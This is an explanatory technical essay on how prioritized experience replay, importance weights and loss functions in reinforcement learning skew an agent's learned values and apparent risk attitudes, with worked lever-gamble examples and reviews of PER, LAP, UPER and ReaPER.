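# How salience-weighted replay could skew the values and risk attitudes agents learn

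## Replay, salience and learned preferences

Replay means learning again from a stored experience. Machines do it by resampling records from a memory buffer, and brains do it by reactivating the neural activity that accompanied the original event. Both favor some experiences over others. Some artificial agents return most often to the events they predicted least accurately. *Multiple routes to enhanced memory for emotionally relevant events* (Rouhani, Niv and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a lottery win and a bear attack, which people remember far longer than an ordinary day.

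This selectivity usually helps, because a learner can gain a lot from rare and important events but encounters them too seldom to learn everything from the events alone. But a learner that replays some events more often than they happened may misjudge how often they happen. Risky choices are the most exposed to this mistake, because a risky option sometimes turns out very well or very badly, and those outcomes tend to stand out.

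### How an agent learns what a choice is worth

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. For example, an agent might have two levers to choose from. The safe lever gives a reward of 5 on every pull. The risky lever gives 5 on eight pulls out of ten, 15 on one and −5 on one, so its average is also 5. The agent doesn't know these rewards at the start, so it keeps a learned value for each lever, which is its estimate of the reward from a pull. It pulls the lever with the higher learned value, except for an occasional random pull to find out more.

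After each pull, the agent compares the payoff with its estimate. The difference is the prediction error, and the agent adjusts its estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate. In *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, Diederen and Fletcher (2020) give the example of a person who expects £10 and receives £16. The error is £6, so with a learning rate of one half, the next expectation is £13. Learning stops when the error reaches zero.

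Most tasks last longer than one pull, and the reward may come many steps after the decision that earned it. The agent then needs the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r$ is the reward just received. The middle term is the estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at its end and a discount of 0.9. After the first success, the last step has a value of 1 and the earlier steps are still at 0. On the next run the step before it rises to 0.9, and on the following run the step before that rises to 0.81. Each estimate is part of the target for an earlier one, so errors also spread backwards.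 The levers have no next state, so their TD error is the payoff minus the estimate.

The agent is trying to learn an average. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), a recent attempt to improve on replay by TD error, defines the value of an action as the mean of all the returns that might follow it, regardless of their spread. Both levers are therefore worth exactly 5, and a standard agent that has learned correctly has no reason to prefer either.

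The simplest agents discard each experience after a single update. This wastes data, and it makes training unstable because consecutive experiences resemble one another. A replay buffer addresses both problems by storing each transition (state, action, reward, next state) so that the agent can learn from random draws. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), known for learning Atari games from the screen image, used such a buffer. In the version that *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) used as its baseline, the buffer held the last million transitions and the agent drew 32 of them for every four new ones, so it replayed each about eight times.

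Those draws were uniform, so experiences were replayed in the proportions in which they had occurred. Schaul and colleagues thought this inefficient and built an artificial task to show why. An agent must make $n$ correct moves in a row to reach a reward, and any wrong move ends the attempt. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, about once in a thousand attempts when $n$ is ten, so the buffer holds one success among many near-identical failures. Prioritized experience replay (PER) is more likely to draw transitions with larger TD errors, so the agent replays the success often while it can still learn from it. On the Atari benchmark, DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

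Schaul and colleagues noted that prioritizing replay changes the solution that the estimates converge to. Importance weights, which shrink the updates from over-sampled experiences, can cancel this effect. They also warned that TD error can be a poor guide to what to replay when rewards are noisy, as they are in a gamble. An agent that has already learned the right value for the risky lever still gets an error of magnitude 10 whenever the lever returns 15 or −5, and more practice will not remove those errors.

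### What replay could skew

A risk attitude is a preference between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average. When told the odds for the two levers, a risk-averse agent pulls the safe one, a risk-seeking agent pulls the risky one, and a risk-neutral agent has no preference. Diederen and Fletcher report that people generally prefer the safe option, though this preference varies from person to person and weakens when little money is at stake. Monkeys working for juice become more risk-averse when they are thirsty.

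A learner stores its value estimates as numbers, but its risk attitude is a pattern in its choices. Suppose the agent's estimate for the risky lever slips from 5 to 4. It will now pull the safe lever and look risk-averse, even though it has no dislike of variation and its estimate is simply wrong. If the safe lever had paid 2, the same error would not have changed its choices. Someone can also know the odds exactly and still prefer the sure thing. Safe choices alone therefore don't show whether a learner's estimates are wrong.

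Distortion can also enter through the reward itself. Developers often have no formula for good behaviour, so they collect human judgements of it and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's scores then train an agent. If the judges lean on the failures that stuck in their minds, the scores may lean the same way. An agent with perfectly uniform replay would then learn accurate values for a slanted reward. More experience could put a wrong value estimate right, but it would not help here, because the agent has no other reward to check against. ("Value" throughout means expected reward. Whether the agent has good values in the moral sense is another matter, although a slanted reward model can affect that as well.)

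### Surprise, valence and arousal

The salience of an experience can refer to its surprise, valence or arousal. Surprise is the size of the prediction error, whatever its sign. Valence is whether the experience is good or bad for the learner. Arousal is the intensity of the emotional response, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

Rouhani and colleagues use a tax bill to distinguish surprise from the outcome itself. Suppose you expect a refund of $1,000 but learn you owe $1,000. The outcome is −$1,000. The signed prediction error is −$2,000, which combines how bad the news is with how unexpected it is. The surprise is its absolute value, $2,000. If you had known about the bill for months, the loss would be the same and the surprise would be zero, but paying it may still upset you a good deal.

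Researchers have often failed to separate valence, arousal and surprise, partly because they tend to occur together. *Memory recall in arousing situations* describes a standard set of emotional photographs in which the very pleasant and the very unpleasant pictures both tend to rate high on arousal, so comparing memory for those pictures with memory for dull ones varies valence and arousal at once. Psychologists accordingly have both arousal-centred accounts of emotional memory, which attribute the effects to intensity, and valence-centred ones, in which good and bad events have different effects. *The Effects of Individualized Arousal on Recognition Memory of Words* treats the two as compatible. A brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of emotional memory enhancement*, supports keeping both, since differences between negative and positive material remained after its analysis accounted for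 how aroused people felt. Surprise tends to raise arousal, but in the experiments on learning about electric shocks that Rouhani and colleagues review, large prediction errors predicted memory independently of arousal.

Replay weighted by surprise, valence or arousal would distort learned values in different ways. Replay by surprise favours outcomes that are much better or worse than expected, and stops favouring an outcome once the learner can predict it. Replay by valence shifts estimates in only one direction, so a learner that replays bad outcomes more often becomes pessimistic about anything that ever goes wrong. Replay by arousal favours both extremes, as surprise does, but the effect may not fade with familiarity, because a dreaded event can stay intense long after the learner has come to expect it.

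### Replay and marking in the brain

People and animals need the hippocampus, a brain region, to form new memories of events and places. During sleep and quiet rest, groups of its neurons fire in sequences that trace paths through a familiar environment. These are often paths the animal has recently taken, traced at many times the original speed. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, reviews the evidence and cautions that the name "replay" is too narrow, since some sequences run backwards and others trace shortcuts the animal never took.

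Emotional arousal releases noradrenaline, which activates the amygdala, a small structure close to the hippocampus. The amygdala then modulates how other areas consolidate the memory. Rouhani and colleagues stress that it does not store the memory itself.

The amygdala may mark an experience as important, and hippocampal replay may go over it again. Schaul and colleagues drew on this similarity when they introduced PER, citing rodent studies in which events with large TD errors seemed to be replayed more often. The analogy is limited because a buffer returns an exact record with a known probability, and researchers cannot read either the record or its probability directly from a sleeping rat.

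### From a marked experience to a changed choice

Together, these pieces suggest a causal chain. Something marks an experience as salient, and the learner replays it more than other experiences. The extra replays shift the learner's estimate, which changes its choices and therefore what it experiences next.

Any link in this chain can fail. Importance weights can stop the extra replays from moving the estimate. People also do not necessarily learn more from the events they remember better. Rouhani and Niv (2021), in *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, found that prediction errors affect both learning and memory, but across the reward experiments that Rouhani and colleagues review, learning rate and memory strength were uncorrelated. Evidence that people remember surprising events well therefore supports only the start of the chain.

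Suppose every link holds, and an agent pulls the risky lever ten times with results that match the odds exactly: eight payoffs of 5, one of 15 and one of −5. These total 50, for an average of 5. If the agent replays the −5 five times for every replay of each other payoff, it is in effect averaging fourteen payoffs that total 30, and its estimate drops to 2.14. Its estimate for the safe lever is still 5, so it pulls that one. The agent has recorded every payoff accurately but replays them in the wrong proportions.

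The result depends entirely on which payoff earns the extra replays.

| What decides the extra replays | Payoffs the agent counts five times | Estimate for the risky lever | Choice against a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform replay) | none | 50/10 = 5 | no preference |
| Negative valence | −5 | 30/14 = 2.14 | safe lever |
| Arousal | 15 | 110/14 = 7.86 | risky lever |
| Surprise | 15 and −5 | 90/18 = 5 | no preference |

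The arousal row assumes that intensity follows the bare size of the payoff, so that losing 5 is no more stirring than winning 5. For a person who takes losses harder, it would drift towards the row above. The surprise row comes out even only because this gamble has matching extremes. Give the lever nine payoffs of 6 and one of −4, and the average is still 5, but the lone surprise is a bad one and counting it five times pulls the estimate down to 2.43. With nine payoffs of 4 and one of 14, the estimate climbs to 7.57. The same agent with the same replay rule would look risk-averse at one lever and risk-seeking at the other. (The factor of five is arbitrary. In a real prioritized buffer the weights also shift as learning goes on, because the agent measures each TD error from its current estimate.)

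A learner's choices also shape what it experiences next, which can bias it even without any salience. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the hot stove effect, in which learners try an option less after it has gone badly and so miss the chance to find out that they were merely unlucky. In one example, payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if its average is positive but only once more if it is negative. A starting average of +1 is therefore diluted to an expected final average of 1/6, while a starting average of −1 is diluted only to −2/3. Across many such learners, the mean final average is −0.141 and 58.7% end up below zero, even though each learner weighs all its payoffs equally. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but it can affect even an agent that still tries the risky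 option now and then.

The hot stove effect makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which a learner avoids a fair gamble, because it could produce the same behaviour without replay. It also affects underestimates and overestimates differently. The agent that values the risky lever at 2.14 rarely pulls it again, so few new payoffs arrive to dilute the −5. The agent that values it at 7.86 keeps pulling, and in Denrell's setting, where an overestimate comes from a lucky streak, the new payoffs would correct it. But if each new 15 also counts five times, the estimate stays near 7.86 however long the agent plays.

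## How sampling by surprise changes the value that is learned

The value an agent learns under prioritized replay depends on how the extra replays balance against the importance weights. For an idealized buffer, this value can be calculated exactly, and it depends as much on how the agent penalizes its errors as on how often it replays them.

### How the buffer chooses

Schaul and colleagues gave every stored transition $i$ a priority:

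$$p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the TD error from the last time the agent learned from that transition. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ ensures that a transition can still be sampled after its error has fallen to zero. A new transition has no recorded error, so it enters with the highest priority so far and is usually replayed soon.

An agent could always replay the transition with the highest priority. On the artificial task with one rewarded sequence of moves, an agent using this greedy rule needed far fewer updates than one using uniform replay. But Schaul and colleagues saw several problems with the rule. The agent updates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so an experience that looked unsurprising at first might drop out of the buffer without being replayed again. One noisy reward could give a transition top priority. And a neural network's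 errors shrink slowly, so the agent would keep replaying the same few experiences and overfit to them.

They therefore drew transitions at random, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly priority affects sampling. At 0 every transition is equally likely to be sampled, and at 1 a transition with twice the priority is sampled twice as often. Schaul and colleagues chose 0.6 after a coarse search on a few games, so a transition with ten times the priority is sampled about four times as often.

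"Prioritized Experience Replay" also tests a version that uses only the rank of each error, so the largest error gets the same priority however large it is. This version was expected to cope better with outliers, but on Atari it performed about as well as the version based on error size. The paper suggests this may be because its agents clipped all rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which had already removed the outliers. Clipping also limits what the Atari results can tell us about risk, because it turns a reward of 15 into a reward of 1.

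The priority does not depend on the sign of the error. Schaul and colleagues tried giving good surprises more priority than bad ones of the same size, which would have made priority depend on valence as well as surprise. They reasoned that things can go worse than expected in many ways and better in only a few, so a good surprise carries more information. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

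### Correcting for the extra replays

To cancel the effect of the extra replays, the agent multiplies each update by the importance weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. With $\beta = 1$, a transition that comes up four times as often as under uniform replay moves the estimate a quarter as far each time, and the two effects cancel. With $\beta = 0$ there is no correction. The agent also divides all the weights by the largest one, so that they can only shrink an update.

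Schaul and colleagues started $\beta$ at 0.4 and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training. The agent's behaviour and its targets are changing early in training anyway, so they guessed that a small bias would do little harm until the estimates were close to settling. When they compared this kind of sampling with and without full correction on a few games, full correction slowed early learning, but it lowered the risk of settling too soon on a poor solution and sometimes led to better final scores.

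The version of PER behind the result on 49 Atari games had no importance weights. Instead, it gradually lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0, so that sampling was uniform by the end. The weighted version was combined with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. Adding weighted PER raised the median score over 57 games from 111% to 128%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%.

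Both schedules leave the bias in place for most of training and remove it at the end. An agent that stops early, or that keeps learning with $\beta$ below 1, retains some of the bias. The weights also cannot supply the experiences that the agent avoided while its estimates were skewed.

PER is more than a decade old, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it with the same formulas. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) lists twelve leading Atari algorithms published since PER appeared, ten of which use it. One of the exceptions, Dreamer-v3, uses uniform replay because it is easier to implement, although its developers found that PER improved the results. In reinforcement learning as a whole, though, uniform replay is still by far the most common choice.

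Newer versions often add a preference for recent experience. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) lowers a transition's priority as it ages, so the older of two transitions with equal errors is less likely to be sampled. PER is also used to train language models. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the original formulas, though *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes a tendency in this setting to favour high-reward samples, which is selection by valence.

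### What the agent is really minimizing

To train a value estimate, an agent needs a loss function, usually the squared error, which turns each error into a penalty. Training then adjusts the estimate to reduce the average penalty. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, showed that changing how often the agent samples each transition has the same average effect as sampling uniformly with a different loss.

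Suppose the penalty is the error raised to some power $\tau$, written $\frac{1}{\tau}|\delta|^{\tau}$. When the agent replays a transition, its target pulls the estimate towards itself. The strength of that pull is the slope of the penalty, $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$. PER changes the average pull in two ways. It draws the transition with a probability proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, and it multiplies the update by an importance weight proportional to $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$. Multiplying all three gives

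$$|\delta|^{\alpha}\times|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}\times|\delta|^{\tau-1} = |\delta|^{(\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta)-1}$$

Uniform replay would produce the same pull if the penalty had the power $\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta$. The omitted constants are the same for every transition, so they affect the size of the steps but not where the estimate settles.

The proof assumes that the priorities reflect the agent's current errors and that $\epsilon$ is zero. Real buffers violate both assumptions, the first more seriously, because most stored errors date from an earlier version of the agent. The result also concerns only the average update, and two methods with the same average can still differ in how much their individual updates vary.

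The power matters because it decides which summary of the outcomes the agent learns. An estimate settles where the pulls from above and below are equal:

- With power 1, every target pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The estimate settles with as many targets above it as below, which is the median.
- With power 2, the pull is proportional to the distance, and the estimate settles at the mean.
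- With power 3, a target twice as far away pulls four times as hard, so the estimate moves towards the outliers. With ever higher powers it approaches the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes, however rare they are.

With Schaul's settings and a squared error, the power starts at $2 + 0.6 - 0.24 = 2.36$ and falls to 2 as $\beta$ rises to 1. Without importance weights, the power stays at 2.6, and the learned value of a lever that pays 6 nine times in ten and loses 4 otherwise would settle at 3.98 instead of the true average of 5. As in the earlier example with fivefold replays, symmetrical outcomes cancel out, so the bias shifts only the values of lopsided gambles, towards the longer tail.

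Even with full correction, an agent may not learn the mean. DQN traditionally uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear for larger ones. With this loss, the effective power for large errors starts at 1.36 under Schaul's settings and falls to 1 as the correction becomes full. Importance weights then restore what uniform replay would have learned, and uniform replay with a Huber loss already leans towards the median when errors are large. Such an agent would tend to undervalue an action with a rare jackpot and overvalue one with a rare disaster, even though it replays surprises more often.

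The formula also shows that an agent can replay surprising events more often and still learn the exact average. With power 1 in the loss, $\alpha = 1$ and no importance weights, the effective power is 2, since the extra replays make up for the weaker penalty. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, of all the combinations of sampling and loss with the same average update, this kind has the least variable updates, because every step is the same size. The bias therefore comes from a mismatch between the sampling and the loss.

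### Two repairs and their scores

Fujimoto and colleagues used this result to correct PER. Their version, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized (LAP) replay, uses the Huber loss and drops the importance weights. Transitions with errors below 1 all get the same priority, so the squared part of the loss keeps its power of 2. For larger errors the priority is $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, which gives an effective power of $1+\alpha$. They also gave the matching loss for uniform replay, the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL). LAP and PAL have the same average update, but only LAP replays surprising transitions more often, so comparing them separates the effect of the extra replays from that of the changed loss.

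They first tried both on five simulated movement tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, using an algorithm called TD3 that normally trains on squared errors. The hardest task was Humanoid, which involves controlling a simulated human body. These are the average scores over ten trials:

| Method on Humanoid | Sampling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | uniform | about 6,437 |
| TD3 with PER | by TD error | 5,629 |
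| TD3 with LAP | by TD error, with a floor | 7,856 |
| TD3 with PAL | uniform | 8,266 |

PER made TD3 worse on this task, as one would expect if outliers were distorting its estimates, and made little difference on the other four. LAP, which replays surprising events more often, and PAL, which samples uniformly, did about equally well on all five tasks. The gain over TD3 must therefore have come from the loss, and the extra replays of surprising events added nothing noticeable.

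The results were different on Atari. Fujimoto and colleagues tested ten games with Double DQN, and LAP beat PER in nine of them, with an average gain of 53%. PAL did worse than PER in six. The extra replays themselves seem to help in these games, perhaps because some of the games have rare rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Schaul and colleagues designed PER for this situation.

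The high scores are not evidence of accurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for PAL, so its effective power for large errors was 1.4, between the powers that give the median (1) and the mean (2). They argue that some movement towards the median can be useful, because a network's targets contain errors and the median is less sensitive to them. But going further did not help, as TD3 with an ordinary Huber loss, whose power for large errors is 1, scored only about 5,039 on Humanoid. The agent with the best score was probably not learning exact averages, yet it scored higher than the agent whose loss was designed to find them.

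### Noise that stays surprising

A gamble like the risky lever keeps producing large errors even after the agent has learned its value. Exploration researchers call a similar difficulty the noisy TV problem. An agent that seeks novelty gets stuck in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image.

A simple test in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* used five levers, each with an average reward of 2. The standard deviation of the rewards ranged from 0.1 for the steadiest lever to 2.1 for the noisiest. Prioritizing replay by TD error sampled the noisiest lever too often and the steadiest too rarely. The final estimates were less accurate than when replay prioritized levers with few updates.

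In that test the noise was symmetrical, so its main effect was to waste practice. Mohammad Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested lopsided noise in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*. An agent moved left or right at random along a chain of 50 states and got a reward only at the right-hand end. A neural network had to learn how much each state was worth. The noise added to the reward averaged zero, so the true values stayed the same.

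Mohammad Panahi's master's thesis (2024) compares uniform replay with several kinds of prioritized replay. It reports that a stripped-down version, which sampled in direct proportion to the TD error and had no importance weights, failed to learn the correct values. The error of this version grew over time, even with carefully tuned settings. Uniform replay and the full version of prioritized experience replay (PER) both reached a low error.

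This fits the loss-equivalence result well. The stripped-down version has $\tau = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so its effective power is 3. When the noise is skewed, that power pulls the estimate away from the mean. The full version uses Schaul's importance weights, which bring the power back to 2. Mohammad Panahi also suggests that outliers misled the agent, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from this pull rather than from other side effects of training a network on a few repeated transitions.

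It helps to separate two effects of noise. Sampling by surprise can move replays from one action to another, so that a noisy lever gets more practice than a steady one. This wastes effort, but in a table of separate estimates each lever's value still averages its own rewards in the right proportions. Sampling by surprise can also move replays among the outcomes of a single lever, from ordinary rewards to extreme ones. This changes the estimate itself. (A neural network blurs the distinction, since practice on one action can change its estimates for others.)

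Mohammad Panahi and colleagues designed a fix that avoids the second effect. Their agent learns to predict the average TD error for each state and action, and uses that prediction as the priority. Chance errors cancel out in the average, so the priority falls towards zero once the value estimate is right. The predicted error at any moment is also the same for every outcome of an action, so an extreme reward gets no more priority than an ordinary one. On the noisy chain, this method did much better than the stripped-down version but was less robust than full PER.

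*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* takes a different approach, called UPER. It trains ten predictors together, each of which estimates the whole range of possible returns. The method compares two quantities. The first, $E$, stands for what the agent could still learn, and combines the disagreement among the predictors with the squared gap between their average prediction and the target. The second, $A$, stands for noise, and is the spread of outcomes that the predictors expect on average. The priority is then

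$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right)$$

This comes from a standard result on estimating an average from noisy measurements, and it gives the uncertainty that one more measurement would remove. If $E$ is 1, an action with a noise variance of 0.25 gets a priority of 0.80, while one with a variance of 4 gets 0.11. The agent therefore practices more on the actions it is likely to learn from.

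UPER had a higher median score than PER across all 57 Atari games, averaged over three runs. It also beat an otherwise identical group of ten predictors that prioritized by TD error, so the improvement did not come only from having more predictors. It did worse on some games, including Breakout.

UPER deals with unequal noise between actions, but its formula still favours extreme outcomes within one action because the target in $E$ includes the reward the agent received. Even when the predictors agree and their average is exactly right, a reward two standard deviations from that average gets a priority of 0.80, while a reward equal to the average gets essentially none. UPER keeps the rest of PER unchanged, so it still relies on importance weights to stop this imbalance from moving the estimate.

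### Errors measured against a wrong target

In a task with several steps, the target is partly an estimate. Suppose an agent correctly believes that a state is worth nothing, but wrongly believes that the next state is worth 10. With no discounting and no immediate reward, the transition between them has a TD error of 10, all of it due to the wrong target. PER gives the transition high priority, and each replay makes the agent's correct estimate of the first state worse.

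Mohammad Panahi and colleagues saw something like this on their chain even without noise. When each state had its own separate estimate, all the prioritized methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network, the stripped-down method's error rose sharply early in training before falling again. They think the network learned too much from the rewarded step at the end and also raised its estimates for nearby states. Those inflated estimates then created new errors further back, which led to more replays. Keeping the targets fixed for 500 updates at a time reduced the spike. Surprise can also make an agent overoptimistic in this way, but the task's only reward was positive, and the effect faded with training.

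Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer proposed a way to discount errors with doubtful targets, called Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay (ReaPER). They start from the observation that the last step of an episode has no next state to estimate, so its target comes directly from the environment. Each earlier target depends on the estimates after it. They therefore give each step a reliability score:

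$$R_t = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the error sizes after step } t}{\text{sum of all error sizes in the episode}}$$

The priority is the size of the TD error multiplied by this reliability score (in practice both are first raised to a power, as in PER). For example, if an episode of three steps has errors of size 2, 1 and 1, the reliability scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the priorities are 1, 0.75 and 1. The first step has twice the error of the last, but the agent is no more likely to replay the first step than the last until it has reduced the errors at the later steps.

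Pleiss and colleagues proved that this should lead to smaller value errors than PER if the bias in each target is no larger than the sum of the errors that follow it. They acknowledge that this condition can fail early in training and report that it tends to hold once the estimates have stabilized. The early failures are significant because wrong targets do the most damage then.

In experiments on three simple control tasks, ReaPER reached a set score in fewer steps than PER, with reductions of 16.6% on Acrobot, 21.1% on LunarLander and 32.6% on CartPole. On ten Atari games, it beat PER in eight and tied in two, with a median improvement of 23% in peak score. The method needs episodes that end, because reliability spreads backwards from the final step.

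These results are hard to reconcile with those of Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, who found no advantage for any kind of prioritized replay over uniform replay on CartPole, Acrobot and two other tasks. Pleiss and colleagues found that PER itself beat uniform replay on both CartPole and Acrobot. They gave every method the same settings and ran each 20 times, while Mohammad Panahi and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method separately and then ran it 100 times. Prioritized replay changes the typical size of an update, so a learning rate that suits one method may not suit another. Separate tuning makes for a fairer test, so the finding of no advantage gives some reason to doubt that prioritizing by TD error helps much on tasks this simple.

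ReaPER also doesn't correct for noise in the final reward. A lever pull is a one-step episode, so no errors follow it and its reliability is always 1. ReaPER then gives the same priorities as PER, and a rare extreme payoff still gets extra replays. Mohammad Panahi and colleagues fixed the noise problem by averaging errors, but their agent still didn't outperform uniform replay in the control tasks. They concluded that noise could not be the main reason why PER so often fails to help.

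### Surprise about the world instead of the reward

In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) left the TD error out of the priority altogether. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, and set each priority to the sum of novelty and surprise. Novelty is high when the agent's network reconstructs the current image poorly. What they call surprise is how badly the agent predicted what the world would look like next, in the network's compressed representation, rather than the size of the TD error. A disappointing reward therefore adds nothing to surprise if the scene still looks as expected.

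The choice between novelty and surprise about the next image changes which outcomes can get extra replays. Novelty depends only on the image before the action, so it gives the same priority to every outcome that could follow. The agent may practise more in unfamiliar places, but novelty alone won't make it replay an action's unusual results more than its usual ones. Surprise about the next image can favour unusual results if they also look unusual. A fall might get extra replays because a toppled body looks strange, while a rare reward might get none if the image looks ordinary.

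Yamani and colleagues ran each method five times on five tasks. Prioritizing by novelty and surprise together matched or beat prioritizing by TD error on four of them. TD error did best on the fifth, Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, but it did poorly on Walker-Walk, where a two-legged body has to keep its balance. When they tested the two signals separately, novelty worked better than surprise on most tasks. They suggest this may be because novelty leads to more varied practice. They measured only the reward the agents earned, so the result doesn't show that novelty gave more accurate values.

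A second version of the method also adds novelty and surprise to the reward itself. This did better still on most tasks, but it affects learned values in a way that importance weights cannot correct. The agent is now learning the value of reward plus a bonus for the unfamiliar, and if it learns that sum accurately, it will prefer an unpredictable option to an equally rewarding familiar one. To someone watching only its choices, the agent would seem to have a taste for risk.

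### Why the results say little about risk

These experiments measured task scores, the number of steps needed to reach a score, or the accuracy of value estimates. None tested the trained agents' risk attitudes.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* came close to testing whether prioritized replay changes an agent's attitude to risk. Its five levers had equal average rewards and different amounts of noise, as such a test requires. But the paper reports how often the agent replayed each lever and how accurate its estimates were, not which lever it would have chosen. It also averages the squared errors over all five levers. Squaring removes the sign, so an agent that undervalued the noisy lever by 1 would get the same result as one that overvalued it by 1, even though the first would avoid the lever and the second would seek it out.

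Task scores are even less informative, because a wrong estimate affects them only if it changes which action the agent ranks highest. Even then, if the error is small, the two actions may be so close in value that the score hardly changes. In the extreme case, the agent chooses between a sure reward and a gamble with the same expected value, and its average score is the same whichever it picks.

In Cliffworld, one of the control tasks that Mohammad Panahi and colleagues used, the agent has to cross a grid next to a cliff, and falling off is a rare disaster that brings a large penalty. Prioritized replay did not improve average performance. But agents with uniform replay did very badly in some runs, even late in training, while those that used averaged TD errors for their priorities seemed steadier. The scores alone don't show whether these steadier agents learned to keep further from the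 edge or walked just as close to it with more accurate estimates.

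## From skewed estimates to risk attitudes

The equivalence that Fujimoto and colleagues proved reduces an agent's sampling, importance weights and loss to one number, $k$, the effective power of the loss. One can use $k$ and a gamble's odds to calculate how much the agent would pay to take or avoid the gamble. These valuations are derived rather than measured in experiments, and they assume that the agent has seen the outcomes in their true proportions, keeps a separate estimate for each gamble and has up-to-date priorities.

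### Rare losses and rare wins

Take a gamble that gives a bad outcome $L$ with probability $p$ and a better outcome $H$ otherwise. The agent's estimate $V$ lies between the two. Each bad outcome pulls it down with strength $(V-L)^{k-1}$, and each better one pulls it up with strength $(H-V)^{k-1}$. The estimate settles where the average pulls balance:

$$p\,(V-L)^{k-1} = (1-p)\,(H-V)^{k-1}$$

Rearranging gives

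$$\frac{H-V}{V-L} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

The left side is the estimate's distance from the better outcome divided by its distance from the bad one. Suppose the gamble has a 10% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, so $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9. With $k=2$, the ratio is 1/9 and the estimate is −10, the true average. With $k=3$, the exponent is one half, so the ratio is 1/3 and the estimate is −25. For a 10% chance of winning 100, the estimates are 10 with $k=2$ and 25 with $k=3$.

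| Loss and replay | Power $k$ | 10% chance of losing 100 | 10% chance of winning 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss, $\alpha=0.6$, no importance weights | 1.6 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Squared error, uniform replay | 2 | −10 | 10 |
| Squared error, $\alpha=0.6$, $\beta=0.4$ | 2.36 | −16.6 | 16.6 |
| Squared error, $\alpha=1$, no importance weights | 3 | −25 | 25 |

The third row uses the settings Schaul and colleagues started training with. An agent with those settings would pay up to 16.6 to escape a risk that costs 10 on average, so it would buy insurance at 12. It would also pay 12 for a lottery ticket worth 10 on average. Its attitude to risk depends on which outcome is rare, so neither "risk-averse" nor "risk-seeking" describes it. If the chance of winning 100 rises to 90%, not winning becomes the rare outcome. The agent then values the gamble at 83.4 instead of 90 and would prefer a sure 85.

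The bias disappears at even odds, because $p/(1-p)$ is then 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power. The estimate is therefore the midpoint for any $k$. An experimenter who offered this agent only 50/50 gambles would conclude that it was risk-neutral.

The bias is proportionally larger for rarer outcomes. With $k=2.36$, the agent values a 10% chance as if it were 16.6%, a 1% chance as if it were 3.3%, and a 0.1% chance as if it were about 0.6%. This only applies to outcomes the agent has experienced, because a disaster that never entered the buffer has no weight.

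Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same kind of equation for a different reason. They wanted agents whose risk attitudes resembled people's, so they passed each TD error through a chosen function before the update. The learned value is then the one at which the transformed errors average zero. Squaring the errors while keeping their signs corresponds to $k=3$, and taking square roots corresponds to $k=1.5$. In their two-outcome example, squaring makes the agent overweight the rarer outcome, and taking square roots makes it underweight that outcome. A replay buffer can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

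The first row of the table may be more worrying for safety. That agent would give up no more than 2.5 to avoid an average loss of 10. With uniform replay, the Huber loss produces an even worse estimate. Its gradient stops growing once an error exceeds 1, so the rare loss of 100 moves the estimate no more than a loss of 2 would. The estimate settles at −0.11, where $0.9 \times d = 0.1 \times 1$ and $d$ is its distance below zero. Replaying surprises more often therefore makes this agent's estimate more accurate, though still much too optimistic.

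LAP, the fix that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, has the same weakness, because its effective loss usually raises large errors to a power below 2. With $\alpha=0.4$, an agent trained with LAP would value the gamble at about −0.7.

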